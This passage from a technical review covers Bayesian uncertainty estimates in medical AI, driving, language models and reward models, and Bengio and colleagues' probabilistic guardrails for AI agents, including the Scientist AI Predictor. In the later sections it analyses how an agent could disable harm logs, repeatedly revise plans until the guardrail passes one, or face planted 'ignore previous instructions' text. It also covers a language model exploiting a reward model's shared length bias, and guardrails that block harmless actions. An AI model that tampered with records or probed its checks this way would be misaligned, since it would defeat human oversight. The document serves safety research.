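In *Calibrated Bayesian Deep Learning for Explainable Decision Support Systems*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) used networks that are Bayesian throughout, with mean-field inference. During training, they penalized predictions that were certain and wrong or uncertain and right. Their main score is the share of predictions that are right and certain or wrong and uncertain.

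On chest X-rays, the Bayesian network without the penalty was right 95% of the time, but its score was only 0.43, so it must have been uncertain about many correct predictions. If a hospital referred every uncertain case, doctors would have to check between 52% and 62% of the X-rays. Adding the penalty and a correction after training raised accuracy to 97% and the score to 0.95, which would reduce referrals to between 2% and 8%.

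This is a large reduction in work, but the score does not measure how many errors the doctors would see. If 95% of predictions are right and certain, 2% are right and uncertain, and 3% are wrong and certain, the score is also 0.95, but the hospital refers none of the errors. The real network did better, because its wrong predictions were much more uncertain on average than its right ones. A referral curve would show how much better, but Xu and colleagues report average uncertainties instead.

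Xu and colleagues also trained retinopathy networks on a quarter of the available data. This reduction raised the average uncertainty of wrong predictions from 0.85 to 1.20 without the penalty, but only from 0.65 to 0.82 with it. They count this stability as an advantage, and the penalised network was also more accurate. But a network trained on less data should be more uncertain, so some of the rise that the penalty suppressed was appropriate.

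Making a network Bayesian can also reduce its accuracy. On photographs of skin lesions, the ordinary network averaged 69% accuracy across lesion types, some of which were very rare. The Bayesian version averaged 64%, or 66% with the penalty. A hospital that switched to the Bayesian version for its uncertainty estimates would start with more errors on rare lesions.

### Rare conditions in intensive care

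Referral can fail for rare conditions even if the overall calibration error is low. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested ordinary networks that used patient records and chest X-rays to predict 25 conditions in intensive care. Referring patients with uncertain predictions lowered the main network's AUC from 0.739 on all patients to an average of 0.705 across the referral thresholds.

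In this study, the main network's calibration error among patients who have a condition was 49%. Such a figure mainly measures how seldom a model recognises these patients, and it is not evidence of miscalibration. If a condition affects 10% of patients and a model gives everyone a risk of 0.1, the model is perfectly calibrated, but the gap between prediction and outcome among patients who have the condition is 90%.

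A system that refers only high-entropy predictions to a doctor would not refer a patient with an estimated 0.1 risk of a rare condition, because that prediction has low entropy. It would classify the condition as absent. A rule based on how harmful each error is could refer the same patient. If missing the condition is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the rule would refer any patient with a risk above 0.05.

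Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised the AUC averaged over thresholds from 0.705 to 0.764, but it also raised the overall calibration error from about 2% to 5%. The gains from reweighting varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

### Evidence from working hospitals

There is little evidence from hospitals that have used such estimates, and the clearest case does not involve a Bayesian neural network. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER, a network that warns nurses in two San Diego emergency departments about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses conformal prediction to identify patients unlike those in its training data, and labels them "indeterminate" instead of raising an alarm. Earlier work found that this reduced false alarms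 by 75%.

In the five months after the hospitals introduced the system, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died, compared with 10.3% before. A statistical model of earlier trends predicted 11.4% without the system. The estimated reduction is therefore 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives. More than half of this estimate comes from the predicted rise in deaths, which nobody could observe. The study was not randomised, and only one of the two hospitals had a significant decrease. It also compared the whole system with no system, so the contribution of the "indeterminate" label cannot be separated out.

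The same group of hospitals has since tried another use of uncertainty. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a version that passes patients to a language model when their risk scores fall in a range where the network's alarms are seldom right. The language model then considers 19 possible diagnoses.

Trials in real conditions can also reveal shifts in the data that tests on old data miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms, and it found more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without affecting patients' care. The new data differed enough from the past data that they had to recalibrate the system's threshold. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*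 simulated a different approach on past cases, in which the system refers mammograms to a radiologist if they look suspicious or if it is unsure about them.

The value of uncertainty estimates also depends on how doctors respond to them. A review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only two studies on telling clinicians how certain an AI system is. One reported better diagnoses overall but worse ones when the system stated high certainty, possibly because clinicians relied on it too much. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that a network had drawn on spinal scans. With uncertainty information, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Greater trust and faster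 review benefit patients only if physicians still notice the network's errors.

### Driving: fitting the posterior to the costs of errors

The medical systems first estimate probabilities and then apply a decision rule to them. Separating these steps does not make decisions worse if the posterior is exact, because the same posterior can be used with any loss function. But an approximate posterior contains errors, and ordinary training does not account for which of them lead to the most harmful decisions.

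Suppose a camera image has 1,000 pixels, of which 5 show a pedestrian and 995 show road. Missing a pedestrian pixel costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1, so the car should treat a pixel as a pedestrian if the probability is above 1/11, or about 0.09. An approximation can take one of two forms:

| Approximation | Pedestrian probability on pedestrian pixels | Pedestrian probability on road pixels | Log-likelihood | Cost of decisions |
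|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.01 | −25 | 50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | −54 | 0 |

Ordinary training prefers A because it fits the many road pixels better, but A misses every pedestrian pixel and B misses none.

Loss-calibrated inference changes the training objective to take account of such costs. Let $u(h,y)$ be the utility of decision $h$ when the truth is $y$, and let $q$ be the approximate posterior. Training maximises

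$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}_{\text{ordinary objective}}+\sum_n\mathbb{E}_q\Bigl[\log\sum_y u(h_n,y)\,p(y\mid x_n,w)\Bigr]$$

where $h_n$ is the best decision for training case $n$ under the current approximation. The added term rewards networks that expect a high utility from these decisions. Its influence depends on the range of utilities. If they all lie between 0.9 and 1, the logarithm varies by at most 0.1 per case and the method behaves almost like ordinary training. If they range from 0.01 to 1, it can vary by 4.6.

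Cobb (2019), in *The Practicalities of Scaling Bayesian Neural Networks to Real-World Applications*, compared a loss-calibrated network with the same network trained by ordinary Monte Carlo dropout. Both labelled every pixel in CamVid, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. In the example images, the loss-calibrated network gave a higher expected utility to the correct labels for cars and pedestrians. For one pedestrian whom the ordinary network was unsure about, the loss-calibrated network was more certain over the body and less certain around the edges.

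Cobb also compared the method with a simpler alternative, which weights the training error more heavily for important categories. On handwritten digits with some deliberately wrong labels, the simpler method could overfit badly because it also gave more weight to the wrong labels. When all the training labels were correct, the two methods achieved similar utility.

These experiments evaluate decisions more directly than a calibration score does, but each decision is only the label for one pixel. A car brakes for whole objects, so missing a few pixels at a pedestrian's edge may not matter if the rest are correct. Cobb's street-scene experiments therefore do not show whether a car would brake in time more often.

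One weakness of the method is that the term it adds to the objective uses the network's own probabilities. If the network assigns a high probability to road where there is a pedestrian, it also computes a high expected utility for the label "road", and only the likelihood can correct this mistake. Even if $q$ could take any form, the best $q$ for given decisions would be the exact posterior multiplied by the expected utilities, not the exact posterior. The resulting probabilities suit one set of utilities, and someone with different utilities should not treat them as calibrated.

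### Language models: a small set of Bayesian weights

Language models have too many weights for most of the methods in use on medical images. Developers often adapt them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With $B$ of size 4,096 × 8 and $A$ of size 8 × 4,096, training adjusts only 65,536 new weights, or 0.4% as many. A posterior that includes the dependence between every pair of weights would need a covariance matrix with about 280 trillion entries for $W$ but only 4.3 billion for the added weights, and further approximations can reduce that number. Researchers call the Laplace approximation over the added weights Laplace-LoRA.

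Di Sipio (2025), in *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering*, tested BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Di Sipio trained LoRA weights in the last two layers, then applied a Laplace approximation only to the final layer, which chooses the answer, and averaged the probabilities over thirty draws from the resulting posterior.

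The ordinary network was already reasonably well calibrated, and the Bayesian version changed this only slightly. When each network withheld its least certain answers, the Bayesian version was slightly more accurate on the rest, whatever share was withheld. The questions were all of a familiar kind, so this does not show whether the network would withhold answers to unfamiliar ones.

In a smaller experiment, only about 7,000 weights were Bayesian, few enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The model still tended to be overconfident on 30 simple questions and gave at least one wrong answer with high confidence. The measured calibration is very uncertain with so few questions, but the result fits the known weakness of last-layer methods, which accurate sampling does not remove.

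LoRA has a similar limitation, since every network drawn from the posterior shares the original weights. Suppose a model learned from its original training text that two medicines are safe to combine, and doctors later discover that they are not. If the adaptation questions never mention these medicines, they do not raise the posterior probability of networks that give a different answer. Some draws may still disagree by chance, but all of them may give the old answer with high confidence. Ensembles of models adapted from the same original, such as the DistilBERT ensembles described earlier, share this problem.

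Multiple-choice questions are also easier to assess than free text because they have a fixed list of answers whose probabilities add up to one. In free text, many different sentences can express the same answer, so anyone estimating the probability that an answer is correct first has to decide which sentences count as equivalent.

### Reward models and the errors their members share

Uncertainty can also affect how developers train a language model. A reward model is a network that scores the language model's outputs during training, usually after learning from people's judgments of which outputs are better. The language model learns to produce whatever scores highly, including outputs whose scores are too high.

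Selection makes these errors worse. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer is then overrated by about 3.2 on average. Averaging several reward models reduces the problem only to the extent that their errors differ. If a share $s$ of the error variance is common to all $M$ members, the standard deviation of the average error is

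$$\sqrt{s+\frac{1-s}{M}}$$

The table shows by how much the best-scoring of the 1,000 answers is overrated.

| Share of error variance in common | One model | Five models | Unlimited number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Half | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

A more cautious approach subtracts a penalty when the members disagree. This discourages outputs that only some members overrate, but not outputs that all of them overrate. If the people who judged the outputs preferred long answers even when the extra length added nothing, every member trained on their judgments is likely to overrate length. The members then agree, so there is no penalty, and the language model learns to write longer answers.

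Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model can also share its errors. Developers can reduce this by using different pretrained models, and can reduce the effect of individual judges' biases by collecting judgments from different people. A Bayesian reward model is also vulnerable to biases that judges share, because its posterior treats their judgments as evidence of quality. If nearly all judges make the same mistake, adding more of their judgments will concentrate the posterior further on that mistake, unless the model allows for biased judges.

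## Using the posterior to block an agent's harmful actions

An AI agent takes actions, such as running commands on a computer, instead of only answering questions. A guardrail is a program that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is too high. The usual Bayesian estimate averages the probability of harm over the posterior. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead taking the estimate from a pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data.

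A theory in this sense is a complete hypothesis about how the world works, including how likely each action is to cause harm. In a Bayesian neural network, each setting of the weights is a theory. The guardrail checks every action as it comes up because tests before release are only spot checks, as Bengio explains in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. A system can pass them and still be dangerous in conditions nobody tested.

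### Three theories about one action

Suppose three theories remain after training, and they disagree about a proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Weight × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.0060 |

The last column adds up to 0.0087, the posterior average, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.01 would allow the action. The cautious rule instead picks the theory with the largest product, C, and uses C's harm probability of 0.6. Under this rule, the guardrail blocks the action.

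A limit of 0.01 suits a user for whom harm is 100 times as bad as stopping. If the posterior weights are right, acting has an expected loss of 0.87 for that user and stopping has a loss of 1, so blocking is the worse choice on average. But the decision depends heavily on the weight of theory C. If C had a weight of 0.02 and A had 0.89, the average probability of harm would be about 0.015 and the guardrail would block the action. An approximate posterior can easily be wrong by that much. And if C is true, the action has a 60% chance of causing harm. The cautious rule aims for a guarantee that holds whichever theory is true.

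### The bound for independent data

The simpler guarantee assumes that the data points are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $h_\tau$ the harm probability that theory $\tau$ gives to the proposed action. Let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory with the largest product $P(\tau\mid D)\,h_\tau$. Bengio and colleagues prove that, once there are enough data,

$$h_{\tau^*}\le h_{\tilde\tau}$$

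With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the true theory, so at some point the true theory has a larger weight than any other. From then on,

$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}\;\ge\;P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}\;\ge\;P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h_{\tau^*}$$

The left inequality holds because the true theory has the largest weight, and the right one holds because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(\tau^*\mid D)$ gives the bound.

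The theorem does not give the amount of data needed, and the bound can fail before that point. If theory C had a weight of only 0.002, its product would be 0.0012, less than B's 0.0018. The rule would then pick B and use its harm probability of 0.02. With a limit of 0.05, the guardrail would allow an action that, if C is true, causes harm 60% of the time.

### The bound for dependent data

An agent's data are not independent, because its past observations affect its actions, which affect what it observes next. The posterior may therefore never concentrate on the true theory. Bengio and colleagues instead use the weaker fact that the true theory's posterior weight rarely falls far below its prior weight.

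To prove this, they follow the inverse of that weight, $W_t=1/P(\tau^*\mid D_t)$, where $D_t$ is the data up to time $t$. Suppose the next observation is $z$. Let $p^*(z)$ be its probability under the true theory and $\bar p(z)$ its average probability under the current posterior. Bayes' rule gives

$$W_{t+1}=W_t\,\frac{\bar p(z)}{p^*(z)}$$

Since $z$ really occurs with probability $p^*(z)$, the expected value of the fraction is

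$$\sum_z p^*(z)\,\frac{\bar p(z)}{p^*(z)}=\sum_z\bar p(z)\le 1$$

where the sum covers every observation that is possible under the true theory. So $W$ never rises on average. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, and the only other theory is that it lands heads 90% of the time. Both theories start with a weight of 0.5, so $W$ starts at 2. Heads lowers the true theory's weight to 0.36 and raises $W$ to 2.8. Tails raises that weight to 0.83 and lowers $W$ to 1.2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average value of $W$ after the flip is still 2.

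Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits how far such a process can climb. If a supermartingale is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches $k$ times its starting value is at most $1/k$. With $k=1/\delta$, this means that

$$P\bigl(\text{the true theory's weight ever falls below }\delta\,P(\tau^*)\bigr)\le\delta$$

where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior weight. If the prior weight is 0.1, there is at most a 5% chance that the posterior weight will ever drop below 0.005.

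The guardrail for dependent data therefore keeps every theory with a large enough weight and uses the highest harm probability among them. It sorts the theories by posterior weight, $w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots$, and keeps theory $n$ if

$$w_n\ge\alpha\,(w_1+\dots+w_n)$$

The parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value keeps more theories. If $\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory $\tau^*$ is always kept. The highest harm probability among the kept theories is then at least the true harm probability, for every action and at every time. In the example with three theories, the decision depends on $\alpha$ as follows.

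| $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Highest harm probability | Limit of 0.01 | Limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.091 | A | 0.001 | Allow | Allow |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.091 | A and B | 0.02 | Block | Allow |
| 0.01 or less | A, B and C | 0.6 | Block | Block |

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that does not use $\alpha$, but it is often useless. It divides the largest product by $\delta\,P(\tau^*)$. If the largest product is 0.006, the prior weight $P(\tau^*)$ is 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.006 / 0.005 = 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

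The chance that the next action passes the guardrail and causes harm is at most the limit plus $\delta$, the chance that the guarantee fails. To cap this total at 0.001, a developer could set both to 0.0005. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.1, $\alpha$ must then be below 0.00005, and any theory whose share of the posterior is slightly larger than $\alpha$ can block an action.

### What the guarantees assume

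Both bounds require a list of theories, finite or infinite, that includes the true one with a prior weight above zero. If the true theory is missing, the posterior can settle on a wrong answer, as in the earlier example with two harm rates. The bounds also assume that the guardrail has the exact posterior weights.

A Bayesian neural network fits these assumptions badly. If its weights can be any real number, there are too many settings to list. A computer stores each weight with limited precision, which makes the list finite, but a network with a million weights of 16 bits each has about $10^{4{,}800{,}000}$ possible settings. If all are equally likely beforehand, the guarantee requires an $\alpha$ smaller than one divided by that number, and the guardrail would keep nearly every network that the data do not contradict outright. Treating networks that make identical predictions as one theory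 would help, but the true theory's prior probability could still be tiny.

The third assumption is a usable definition of harm. The proofs need only a yes-or-no event to which every theory assigns a probability. Bengio and colleagues leave collecting data about harm to future work, but suggest that the posterior can also cover different readings of a written safety rule. For example, two theories could include the same facts but differ on whether deleting an old backup counts as harm. If both stay plausible, the guardrail blocks the deletion.

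### Why a few samples are not enough

In practice, a system would draw some theories from the posterior instead of listing them all. The probability that ten independent draws all miss theory C is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. In 35% of cases, all ten draws are theory A, and then even the cautious rule gives a harm probability of only 0.001. A 95% chance of including C requires 299 draws. The members of a deep ensemble are not draws from the posterior, so this calculation does not give the probability that an ensemble misses such a theory.

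A search aimed at harm is far more efficient. If the system draws each theory with a probability proportional to its product in the table, each draw has a 69% chance of being theory C, and the chance that ten draws all miss it is about 1 in 120,000. Squaring the products first, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, raises the 69% to 90%. Bengio and colleagues suggest this kind of low-temperature sampling, using a neural network trained to propose suitable theories quickly. They list both the search and estimating the posterior as open problems, and add that finding the set of theories for a given $\alpha$ is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

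### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, which is a set of actions with unknown payouts. The problem was small enough to calculate the posterior exactly. There were ten actions, each described by ten features that were either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features paid, and each payout also included random noise with a standard deviation of 1. At the start, the agent assigned equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists.

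If a payout exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was roughly the average payout of the best action, so that action exploded about half the time. The design imitates situations where a user's goal, such as more profit, conflicts with safety. Episodes also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected every action.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of several guardrails and limits. One guardrail used the posterior average, two used the cautious rules, and one used the true harm probabilities, which would not be available in practice.

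- With the posterior average, no agent died when the limit was low. At higher limits, agents died often and generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.
- With the rule for dependent data and an $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward.
- With an $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. Reward rose at first as the guardrail became more permissive, but at a limit of 0.1 agents eventually died too early to collect much.
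- The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the other rule with a low $\alpha$, although its assumptions did not hold here.

For intermediate values of $\alpha$, the cautious rule performed much like the posterior average. It sometimes had more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule when the posterior is exact and the prior is correct.

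Even with the cheating guardrail, the agent often died when the limit was 0.1. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. So the limit on a single action has to be much stricter than the risk a user would accept for the whole task.

In a separate test without blocking, Bengio and colleagues checked how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability. Every theory had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees this in at least 90% of cases for $\alpha=0.0001$ but gives no guarantee for $\alpha=0.001$. For larger values of $\alpha$, the actual share was well above the guarantee. But when $\alpha$ was large, the estimate was usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, and the good overall figure came from less dangerous actions. A developer who tuned $\alpha$ on the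 overall figure could end up with a guardrail that usually underestimates the risk of the most dangerous actions.

### Scientist AI

The nonprofit LawZero, where Bengio and several of the co-authors work, is developing a system that could serve as such a guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) described the plan for this "Scientist AI", which makes predictions but has no goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts it with current assistants, which developers train to please users and which can therefore learn to flatter them or acquire unintended goals.

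*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical safety case for the central component, the Predictor, a neural network that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data separate facts from claims. For example, a flat-earth website's statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward is recorded as the fact that the website made this claim in 2025, and the Predictor has to estimate the probability that the claim is true. This is meant to make its risk estimates reflect the evidence instead of imitating what people say.

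Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its predictions on the world. The paper expresses this as a symmetry, in which swapping future outcomes that were equally likely beforehand must not change how training proceeds. In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the published prediction influences the direction. A Predictor trained with this symmetry can't steer the number towards 5 from both above and below, because any pull towards 5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. The symmetry does not rule out all steering, since the Predictor could still steer the number towards 0.

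The guardrail compares the probability of harm $H$ if the system releases an output with the probability if it withholds the output:

$$\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{withhold}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate. If the difference reaches a set limit, the system withholds the output. Since $Q$ approximates the posterior average, this guardrail no longer uses the most cautious plausible theory. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.001 if the agent does nothing. The action in the example with three theories raises the average probability to 0.0087, so the difference is 2.2. A limit of 2 would block the action, but a limit of 3 would allow it, even though the probability of harm under theory C is 0.6.

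A limit on this scale also conflicts with the cost rule. A rise in harm probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 is an increase of 2.3, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 is an increase of 2.2. If harm is 1,000 times as bad as stopping, the first rise adds an expected loss 0.9 times as large as the loss from stopping, and the second adds one 400 times as large. The system should allow the first rise and block the second, but any limit that blocks an increase of 2.2 also blocks an increase of 2.3.

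### What the safety case proves

The main theorem addresses the worry that training might happen to produce a Predictor that hides serious risks. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen amount, as judged by the exact posterior. They prove that, at every stage of training,

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous})\le C\times R$$

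If random, untrained Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within any group. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the bound is one in a million. The proof only adds up the groups, so the safety case depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. The paper argues they are but does not prove it, and neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

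The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$.

The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure could be wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude, because a single flaw in a Predictor can cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of Predictors consistently underestimate the danger of flattering messages, the share could be close to 1%. According to the paper's appendix, the argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the training objective.

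The argument for a small $C$ is that nothing in the training objective favours dangerous Predictors over safe ones that fit equally well. Bengio and colleagues propose testing both claims by searching for dangerous Predictors among those with a similar fit. This search could refute the claims by finding many, but it could not confirm them even if it found none.

The safety case assumes much of what it would need to show about calibration. It assumes that the Predictor approaches the exact posterior as training continues, and derives from this that the share of questions with confident mistakes tends to zero. An example is an estimate below 0.001 where the exact posterior gives more than 0.002. The result does not establish how much training is needed to make such mistakes rare, and the remaining ones could all concern dangerous actions.

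Even the exact posterior can be a poor guide if the data contain little information about a hazard. Bengio sees an advantage in being able to improve the approximation with more computation alone, without more data. In the example with three theories, however, more computation would only confirm the average of 0.0087, and it would take more data to find out whether theory C is true.

The theorem also does not address whether an honest Predictor's guardrail would be safe over a long series of decisions. Suppose harm starts with a probability of 0.0001, and 100 outputs each raise its log-odds by 0.05. If the increases add up, the final probability is 0.015, about 150 times higher, although each step looked negligible. The paper states safety over a long series as a separate condition that developers must check. It reports no experiments, and it gives requirements for separating facts from claims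 but no finished algorithm.

### Objections to these guardrails

Many readers would object that obtaining the posterior is the hard part. In a forum post about the 2024 paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a co-author agreed and described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

The guardrail can be too cautious even with an exact posterior. Suppose a false theory matches the true one on everything the agent has seen, but gives the deletion of an old log file a 0.6 probability of causing harm. Its prior weight is a hundredth of the true theory's, and data about other actions never change that ratio. If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below 0.005. Once the data have ruled out all other theories, the false one still has about 1% of the posterior, so the guardrail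 blocks the deletion forever and prevents the agent from getting the evidence that would show which theory is true.

The rule for independent data can be even more cautious. If an action is completely harmless under the true theory, that theory's product is zero, so another theory with a weight of one in a trillion can be enough to block the action. Bengio and colleagues list excess caution as an open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the agent evidence about actions it isn't allowed to try.

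An agent might also tamper with the records of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the log records harm. While the log works, both make the same predictions, so no data can separate them. If the agent then disables the log and takes an action with a 90% chance of causing harm, the log shows no harm. That result was certain under the theory about records but had a probability of only 10% under the theory about real harm. After three such actions, the probability of the theory about real harm has fallen by a factor of 1,000 relative to that of the other theory. If the two started out equally probable and $\alpha$ is 0.005, the guardrail now excludes the theory about real harm.

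The guardrail can still prevent the first act of tampering. With a low enough $\alpha$, both theories very probably stay in the set until that act. If the theory about real harm counts tampering itself as harmful, the guardrail blocks the tampering. This works only if the theory classifies the action as tampering, and once an act of tampering succeeds, the evidence starts to favour the wrong theory.

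The agent may also find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Suppose the guardrail wrongly allows one dangerous action in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that submits 3,000 dangerous proposals then has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. It could do this without intending harm, by revising a plan until the guardrail accepts it. The 2024 paper lists such loopholes as an open problem. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues replied in part that the Predictor would treat planted text such as "ignore previous instructions" as a record of what someone wrote, not as a command. They expect only partial robustness and exclude adversarial inputs from the safety case. Feng and colleagues' attacks on Bayesian uncertainty estimates are a reason to take this gap seriously.

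Sometimes publishing an estimate changes the outcome. Suppose a forecast that a bank has a 0.5 probability of failing would cause a panic that makes 0.5 accurate, while a forecast of 0.05 would keep customers calm and also prove accurate. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the first makes failure ten times as likely. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to the software around the Predictor, under explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm.

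Blocking an action can also be harmful, for example if the action is an emergency stop. The 2026 analysis assumes that withholding an output is the safe option. Where it is not, according to the analysis, an agent needs some other cautious default. A harmless Predictor also does not ensure a harmless system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a user can turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal and reporting back what happened.

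*AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Predictor as one of several safeguards and recommends adding different, partly independent controls. If the Predictor misses one dangerous action in 1,000 and a separate check misses one in 100, both miss one in 100,000 if their errors are independent. But if the check misses half of the actions that the Predictor misses, perhaps because both were trained on the same data, both miss one in 2,000.
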